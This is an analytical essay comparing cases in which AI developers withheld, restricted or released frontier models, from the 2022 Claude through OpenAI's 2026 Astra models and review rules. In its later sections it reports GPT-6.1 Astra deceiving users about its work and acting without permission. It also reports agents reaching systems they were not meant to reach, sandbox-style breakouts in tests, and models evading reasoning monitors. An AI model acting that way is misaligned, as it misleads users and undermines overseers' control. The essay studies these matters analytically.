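Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and chose not to release it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the decision on a podcast in February 2026, NDTV reported. He said the company had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. After a competitor launched, Anthropic decided that the race had begun anyway and released Claude in March 2023. Amodei thought that "probably the world gained a few months", and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

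If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic held Claude back before any public incident and lost business by doing so. The evidence about OpenAI's motives lacked this kind of costly restraint. But Amodei was speaking more than three years later, about a decision that reflects well on his company. Anthropic was also barely a year old at the start of 2022 and may not have been ready to run a service for millions of people. Some people on AI forums speculate that word of Claude reached OpenAI and hastened ChatGPT's release. If they are right, the delay benefited the world less than Amodei believes.

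Anthropic may not have had much of a lead either. Its model was ahead of every chatbot the public could use, but OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and Google still had LaMDA. That fall, at least three companies had powerful models that the public hadn't seen, and none of the companies could be sure which model was best.

Anthropic withheld Claude to avoid provoking its rivals into a race, then released it because one of them had launched first. A developer with a secure lead would have neither reason, since nobody else could join a race and no competitor's launch could make further restraint pointless. The case therefore gives little support to either prediction about a leader without rivals, though it's often cited as an example of a company holding back while ahead.

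### GPT-4 and the advice to wait longer

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after it finished training the model. In the meantime, more than 50 outside experts helped test it, according to the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes the model's risks and safeguards. An early version offered advice on where to buy unlicensed guns online, but the released version refused. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its safeguards "remain brittle in some cases".

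The card also discusses acceleration risk, OpenAI's term for the danger that a release would make developers race, lower their safety standards and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. It recruited forecasters with good track records and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and that a quieter launch than GPT-3's would too.

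OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months the forecasters favored, although it had paid for their advice on a risk it considered particularly important. It may have had good reasons, since the forecasters were asked about racing and not about the benefits people would lose by waiting, and OpenAI described its forecasting methods as experimental. It also released the model before one of its outside testers had finished. The Alignment Research Center had found early versions of GPT-4 unable to copy themselves and acquire resources on their own, but it hadn't tested the final version. According to the card, the center would need to test that version, and to train the model further for the task, "before a reliable judgement" was possible.

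As with Claude, much of the argument for delay depended on having rivals. A leader without rivals would have nobody to accelerate, at least at first. But OpenAI's analysis found that GPT-4's international effect would most likely come from increasing demand for competing products in other countries. A leader that wanted to keep rivals from emerging might see that as a reason not to release.

In November 2022, while it was holding back GPT-4, OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a model from the weaker GPT-3.5 series. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4, so GPT-4 made fewer than half as many mistakes. OpenAI's staff therefore already had a much better model when the company began learning from its largest audience yet. A developer without rivals could maintain such a gap for years, but this one lasted months. The best alternative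 explanation for the delay is that GPT-4 needed the extra work to be a good product as well as a safe one. OpenAI spent much of the time training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which served both purposes.

### A company that planned to skip the steps

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with others in 2024 to build superintelligence without releasing a product first. SSI has never shown that it is ahead of anyone, but it belongs with these cases because its founders tried to create one of the conditions a secure lead would bring, freedom from competing for customers.

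In November 2025, Sutskever discussed the plan in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. SSI had raised $3 billion and was still focused on research. Sutskever argued that the money went further than it seemed to, because larger companies spend much of their computing power on serving customers and much of their staff's time on sales and product features. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Even so, SSI is an example of a developer forgoing customers to keep its chips and staff for research.

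When asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He still liked being insulated from what he called the rat race of the market, but saw two reasons to change course: superintelligence might take a long time, and there was a lot of value in having the most powerful AI "out there impacting the world". Over the past year, he had come to put more weight on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. He argued that people find it very hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet, and that reading an essay about a future AI affects them much less than seeing one work.

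Sutskever's argument is close to OpenAI's argument about adjustment, although his company, SSI, had been set up to do the opposite. He had little commercial reason to make it, since SSI had nothing to sell, but he may have been preparing investors for a change of plan. He also warned that he was hedging, and said only that his change of mind might affect what the company did.

Sutskever added that he would expect a gradual release even if SSI went straight to superintelligence, and that the question was what to release first. This is a weaker kind of gradualism than OpenAI's. In the earlier calculation, four equal steps cause a total difficulty of 4, and a single jump causes 16. A company that waits until capability has risen by three units before its first release, then adds the fourth separately, would cause 3² + 1² = 10. The first release accounts for 9 of that 10, and handling later releases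 carefully would not reduce it.

His other argument was that a superintelligence might start out more like a brilliant 15-year-old than a finished expert. It would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work, so deployment would involve a period of trial and error. If he's right, a developer with no rivals would still need to put its best system to work in the economy for it to become useful. But the developer could keep control by offering the system to a few chosen employers rather than to everyone.

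### What the cases have in common

| Case | Evidence of a lead | What the developer did | Reason it gave | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Seven months until a better model existed | Opened a free trial to approved users within weeks, then sold access | Funding and learning from use | Mostly the need for income |
| LaMDA | Insiders' accounts | Released no general chatbot for nearly two years after showing the model | Safety, fairness and quality | Fear for its reputation and search business |
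| Early Claude | Ahead of public chatbots, perhaps not of private ones | Withheld it until March 2023 | Avoiding an arms race | A young company not ready for a mass product |
| GPT-4 | Unclear, since rivals also had private models | Withheld it for seven months, then released it | Safety work and concern about racing | Time to finish the product |
| SSI | None | Was still offering no product in November 2025 | Avoiding market pressure | Nothing good enough to sell yet |

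Being ahead didn't determine what these companies did, and their finances explain their choices somewhat better. OpenAI needed income and let customers try GPT-3 within weeks, while Google could rely on advertising and SSI on its investors' money. Company habits seem to have mattered too. Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 found that OpenAI was the company most likely to restrict a system without closing it completely, and that Google and DeepMind accounted for the most closed systems. There are too few cases to separate the effects of habit and finances, and both releases that no rival prompted came from OpenAI.

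The stakes were also lower than today's. GPT-3 could produce spam and racist stories, but it couldn't break into a well-defended network, so OpenAI risked far less by selling it than it would by selling a model that reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. GPT-4's testers found it poor at exploiting software flaws. A company's willingness to release those models is weak evidence of what it would do with a much more dangerous one.

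Every lead was temporary, and the leaders had good reason to know it. OpenAI could see that Google had the means to build its own GPT-3, and Amodei said a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the new models were. A developer that expects rivals to catch up within a year has a reason to sell its model while it is still better than theirs. A company with a secure lead might therefore release its models less readily than OpenAI released GPT-3 and GPT-4.

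There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Outsiders know about LaMDA, Gopher and the early Claude because their developers eventually talked about them. A company that built a strong model, used it privately and never mentioned it would not appear in any table of cases.

OpenAI's own record is mild evidence that it would keep releasing models. Twice it had a model ahead of anything the public could use, and both times it opened access within months. But OpenAI needed customers and expected competition then, so its record can't show what it would do if neither were true.

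The record provides even less evidence about the main argument for withholding, which is that a developer will keep a model to itself once the model is worth more as a researcher than as a product. Google held LaMDA back out of caution and concern for its business, and Anthropic held Claude back to avoid a race. SSI wanted to save its resources for research, but it had no model doing that research. None of the models in these cases could do much of their developers' work, so the companies that sold them gave up computing power and some secrecy, but little research labor.

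## Models withheld or restricted in 2026

The models withheld or restricted in 2026 were far more useful to their developers than GPT-3 or LaMDA had been. They could find serious software flaws and do part of a researcher's job. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that by September OpenAI believed it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. The company defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks while people direct it.

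A developer with a model like that has a better reason to withhold it than OpenAI had in 2020. But every developer that withheld or restricted a model in 2026 had close rivals, so these decisions are better evidence of how developers respond to danger and competition than of what a developer with a secure lead would do.

### Mythos and "fear-based marketing"

On April 7, Anthropic published a system card describing the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and wanted to give defenders a head start.

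Anthropic had announced Mythos publicly but let almost nobody use it. Judged by OpenAI's reasons for gradual release, this was about half successful. Anthropic learned from outsiders, and anyone with an updated browser benefited. But most people couldn't get used to Mythos by using it, and they had little say in what Anthropic did with it beyond reacting to what the company had published.

Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". The accusation has some merit, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling investors that the model is extraordinary, and people without access can't easily check the claim. Critics had made the same complaint about OpenAI over GPT-2.

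Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing fixed too many flaws for the danger to have been invented, but Claude had rated many of the reported flaws as more serious than they were.

OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model of its own that same month, so Altman can't have objected to limited access as such. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* called for giving defensive tools to trusted users across society. It predicted that the strongest cyber abilities wouldn't stay within a few American laboratories for long, because techniques spread and competitors catch up. Anthropic had restricted Mythos for much the same reason, and the two companies disagreed mainly about how forcefully to describe the danger.

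Both were trying to gain time before rivals and attackers caught up. A developer with a secure lead would have more time but less reason to get the tools to defenders quickly, because attackers could get similar abilities only by stealing or misusing its model.

Anthropic kept selling other models while it restricted Mythos. Opus 4.7 was on sale in the spring, and Fable 5.1 came out in September. One of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues had predicted something close to this. In October Anthropic widened access and divided it into three tiers, but it still chose who could use its strongest tools for finding flaws.

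### The government's request over GPT-5.6

In late June, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, and officials were worried about how people could misuse the model.

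From outside, the result would look like an ordinary staged release. But OpenAI's doctrine assumes that a company chooses the pace and that governments respond to what it has released. Here officials intervened before the public had seen anything, which counts a little against OpenAI's view that institutions react mostly to systems in use. They may have been reacting to Mythos, though, in which case they learned from a model under limited access what OpenAI would expect them to learn from a public one.

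Officials were also stricter than OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, as High rather than Critical for cybersecurity, and its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't require outside approval of each customer for a High model.

The restricted preview probably lasted ten weeks at most, since OpenAI was describing GPT-5.6 as one in a series of launches by September 1. Researchers at the security firm Calif were using GPT-5.6 Sol to attack PHP by early August, but a trusted preview would likely include security firms.

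The request would have made just as much sense if OpenAI had no competitors. A government worried about a model's misuse would worry at least as much if one company were far ahead, and would have only one company to watch.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had been tightening its controls since July, after AI agents at several companies got into systems they weren't supposed to reach. On the night of August 6, its staff concluded they couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every task in which the model acted as an agent.

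By September 1, OpenAI was sure. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score may have been inflated, because Astra could have read about the flaws in training. So OpenAI built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

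OpenAI released Astra anyway, after deciding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still worked. If each attempt succeeded independently, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within eight tries (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). The attacker's real odds should be worse, because OpenAI also scans conversations for abuse, treats suspicious accounts more strictly and shuts down operations it detects.

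OpenAI also decided to withhold Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities from most customers. It reserved them at first for a small group of testers and planned to offer them more widely to defenders later through a program called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt harmless work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would stop some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

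A developer can therefore release some of a model's abilities generally and limit access to others. This is a sensible compromise, but it complicates the doctrine's claim that release helps society adjust. The public began getting used to a version of Astra without the ability most likely to cause trouble, and rivals or thieves may spread that ability next.

The rollout began within days of the announcement. On October 7 OpenAI announced GPT-6 "for everyone". It published a safety update that day on two other models in the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so many new users may have been getting one of those instead of Astra. A specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on November 5.

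OpenAI began releasing Astra about four weeks after first warning about it. That is a short time for the first model to reach Critical, the highest level of danger in the company's framework. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release. The quick release may reflect good preparation, since its engineers had been strengthening the same protections with every launch since February, but OpenAI itself decides when safeguards are adequate, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

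### Pachocki's case for slowing down

Days after the rollout began, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the world wasn't ready for what came next (Pachocki, 2026). He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (scaling means training models with ever more computing power). He also thought one company's restraint wouldn't be enough, and called for international coordination and for safety standards that developers would have to meet before continuing.

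He based this on how little developers understand the systems they build. He wrote that AI is "grown more than designed" and that each large training run is an experiment that sometimes surprises the people running it. Training can teach a model to behave well in the situations it covers, but nobody has a good theory of how the model will behave in new ones. Developers therefore have to observe what a model does, and OpenAI has mainly done this by reading the reasoning the model writes out as it works.

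Pachocki thought this method was getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of pressure to look good. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. He expected progress to depend more and more on whether developers could trust their monitoring.

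This differs a good deal from the doctrine that OpenAI published in March 2025.

| | OpenAI's 2025 statement | Pachocki's 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| What the next systems will be like | Further points in a series of increasingly useful systems | Jumps at least as large as recent ones, with AI driving more of the work |
| Where safety lessons come from | Largely from using today's systems in the world | Monitoring, alignment research and increasingly automated researchers |
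| What to slow down when risk rises | Mainly release | Training |
| What it takes besides OpenAI | Time for society to adapt | Slower work by all laboratories and binding safety standards |

Pachocki still wanted OpenAI to use strong, aligned AI to defend infrastructure, and he listed a personal AGI for everyone among the company's aims. But he never argued that public use makes the next model safer, which had been the doctrine's central claim. The essay is about research, not products, so the omission doesn't mean that OpenAI has dropped the idea. It does suggest that the chief scientist expects to learn the most important lessons before release.

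If he's right, gradual release addresses a shrinking share of the danger. A model that can break out of its test environment may do harm before it is released, and a slower launch wouldn't prevent that.

Pachocki's argument for continuing depends on rivals more than the 2025 doctrine did. The strongest reason he saw to train much smarter models quickly was to build defenses against "the dangers posed by other AI". Kahn found this circular, since it means responding to the dangers of powerful AI by building more of it. It isn't circular if other developers will build such systems whatever OpenAI does, and Pachocki seems to believe they will. In August he had told reporters of the need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Without such developers, he would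 lose most of his reason for hurrying.

Rivals also affect what OpenAI builds. Pachocki wrote that the company was steering its research toward self-improving AI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, and that it gave mathematics less priority as a result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary that borrows the essay's title, would have preferred the opposite and blamed competitive pressure. The aim of staying at the frontier may conflict with the promise to stop alone if necessary, since stopping could mean falling behind rivals. OpenAI needs a rule for choosing between the two, but Pachocki did not give one.

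### The release OpenAI called off

Three weeks later, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the company's annual developer conference was a day away.

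*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it deceived users more often about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Instead of releasing it, OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models.

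The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer than anything else in OpenAI's record to a case where release would have made money but safety concerns weighed against it. Anthropic was close behind OpenAI, and Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon two days after the cancellation. The case shows that close competition does not always force a company to release a finished model.

The decision is less impressive for two reasons. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, so the model was a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Waiting also probably cost OpenAI little, because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Suppose Astra earned 4 a year and the new model would have replaced it and earned 5. Waiting a year would cost OpenAI 1, or 3 if rivals took half of Astra's sales in the meantime. A developer without rivals would lose only 1.

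The doctrine's premise that laboratories can't foresee everything is still true, but in the year's clearest case of a model too unreliable to sell, OpenAI's researchers found the problem through internal testing, without a public release.

By the doctrine's own reasoning, skipping a release makes the next step larger and more difficult. OpenAI published safety results in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series, but the Astra line went straight from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, which the public can now use. In the earlier calculation, four equal steps had a total difficulty of 4. If a developer cancels one release and the next model covers two steps, the total is 1 + 1 + 2² = 6. To avoid this, a company has to slow its research along with its releases. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, but those eleven days were much shorter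 than the gap the cancellation left.

Senator Chris Van Hollen welcomed the decision but complained that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing", according to a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026), a news forum post. Van Hollen had earlier asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra and was still waiting for answers to his questions about it.

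### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI spent the autumn turning these decisions into rules. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, called for common measurements and incident reports across countries. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day of the cancellation, proposed requiring developers to have written safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't yet make one as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings behavior that nobody planned.

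The rule OpenAI announced on November 18 is more concrete. A model and its safeguards must now pass one safety review before staff can use the model outside the research environment, and another before customers can use it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes both reviews. In the first, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch it when it doesn't. Staff then use it with access to the internet and the company's systems. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and studies the alerts from staff use, and outside groups test the most capable models.

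OpenAI acknowledged that demanding more evidence slows its releases. It also disclosed that it had held back models other than GPT-6.1 Astra when they needed more time.

The rule makes OpenAI's own staff the first large group to use each new model. This is reasonable, since staff can report trouble and the company can read the records. OpenAI had learned the value of such monitoring in July from the long-running model whose access it paused. But the rule also lets a model stay in internal deployment indefinitely, because it sets conditions for moving a model forward but no deadline. A company with a secure lead could follow the rule exactly, pass every review for staff use and never request the final review for outside release.

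OpenAI also wants other laboratories to accept such checks. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that the company wanted the first shared check to measure how well people can monitor a model, the ability Pachocki feared losing. To help judge when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, along with other tests. It did not say where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

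### Whether wider access waited for rivals

If competition drives developers to release their models, they should tend to widen access after a rival has caught up. The 2026 dates loosely fit this pattern.

| Model | Restriction or delay began | Nearest rival | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | GPT-6 Astra, released in early September without its strongest cyber abilities | Three tiers of limited access in October |
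| GPT-5.6 | Late June | Mythos, already with partners since April | By September 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 7 | Fable 5.1, released on September 1 | Early September, then GPT-6 "for everyone" on October 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | Perhaps Fable 5.2, released on November 9 | None, but its successor had risk ratings by November 18 |

Anthropic widened access to its strongest tools about a month after OpenAI began releasing Astra, a model that could find unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems. The dependence claim predicts this order, but Astra's public version lacked those abilities, so customers couldn't get from OpenAI what Anthropic was withholding. Anthropic may instead have learned enough from its first partners to trust more partners.

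GPT-5.6 is weak evidence of how rivals affect OpenAI's releases, because officials asked for the preview and nobody has published a comparison good enough to show whether Mythos was already ahead. If Mythos was ahead, having a close rival didn't prevent the restriction.

The timing of GPT-6 Astra is more suggestive of competitive pressure. On September 1, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were ready, and it began the rollout within the week. Astra was slightly ahead on Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI hadn't waited for a rival to match it, but its nearest competitor had just launched. Anthropic then took the lead with Fable 5.2 on November 9. EconoTimes reported that by November 18, OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra in the High tier for AI self-improvement. Nine days is too short to build and test a frontier model, but OpenAI could have timed the announcement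 of a nearly finished one in response to Fable 5.2.

Leading developers launch models so often that such coincidences are easy to find. Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.2 all came out between September 1 and November 30. The ten-day periods starting on their release dates cover 30 of those 91 days, so two OpenAI announcements made at random times in that span would both fall inside them about one time in nine. Adding a fourth period for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 would raise that to roughly one in five. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI times its releases to answer its rivals.

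The length of the delays may be more informative. OpenAI's delays ranged from about four weeks for GPT-6 Astra to at most ten for GPT-5.6. GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled, and the ratings for its successor came about seven weeks later. By contrast, Google held back LaMDA for nearly two years when no competitor had a popular chatbot. This fits a weaker version of the dependence claim, in which competition limits how long a company can go without releasing a new model but doesn't force it to release every model.

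Even that version is hard to reconcile with Mythos. Six months after announcing it, Anthropic was still restricting access, although OpenAI and Google were close behind. It could do so because it had other strong models on sale. Competition seems to have required Anthropic to keep a good product on the market, but not to offer its best one to everyone.

### Danger, a lead, government pressure or scarce chips

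Developers cited danger as the reason for most of these decisions, but they may have had other reasons. The table rates how well each reason explains what happened.

| Decision | Danger | Protecting a lead | Government pressure | Scarce computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting Mythos Preview | Strong | Possible | Little sign | Possible |
| Staggering GPT-5.6 | Strong, in officials' view | Weak | Strong | Weak |
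| Delaying and limiting GPT-6 Astra | Strong | Weak | Some | Possible |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | Strong | Weak | Some | Possible |

The evidence that danger was the real reason for a restriction is strongest where the developer described a specific fault or ability and matched the restriction to it. OpenAI limited Astra's cyber abilities because tests had shown that the model could attack well-protected systems, and it made the model's other abilities available to everyone. A company looking for an excuse to withhold Astra wouldn't have restricted it so narrowly. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over two measured failures, though it published less about them. Anthropic's reason is also credible, but it restricted its whole model, and a restriction that broad would have served other purposes equally well.

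Government pressure clearly explains only the GPT-5.6 preview, though it may have mattered a little for the others. OpenAI planned to have government agencies test Astra, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while a senator was questioning the company's judgment. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). After that, launching a model that his own researchers distrusted would have embarrassed Altman.

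A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out. Serving about 50 partners takes far fewer chips than serving the public, so a shortage would also have given Anthropic a reason to restrict Mythos. OpenAI was so short of chips that summer that it turned away some subscribers, and its own researchers were using a lot of computing power. Kahn reported that the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on AI agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000. At $600 a day, 250 working days come to $150,000 a year, about what 62 customers pay for a $200 monthly plan. But a shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI would release GPT-6 Astra in September and cancel a slightly better model weeks later, unless the new one needed much more computing power to run.

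Protecting a lead is the weakest explanation for withholding these models. OpenAI had hardly any lead to protect when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and it risked losing what lead it had by doing so. Developers do hide some things from competitors even when they release a model. OpenAI has concealed its models' full reasoning from users since o1-preview, and Pachocki explained in a footnote that preventing distillation was a secondary reason. His main reason was to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look presentable, because such pressure would make it less useful for monitoring.

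The prediction that developers will withhold models that speed up AI research has not held for OpenAI so far. It began releasing Astra the same week it described how much research its agents were doing, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public despite the model's High rating for self-improvement. These agents still needed a lot of supervision, though. More than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, and researchers rarely trusted them with high-level planning. OpenAI would be far more tempted to withhold the more independent AI researcher it hopes to build.
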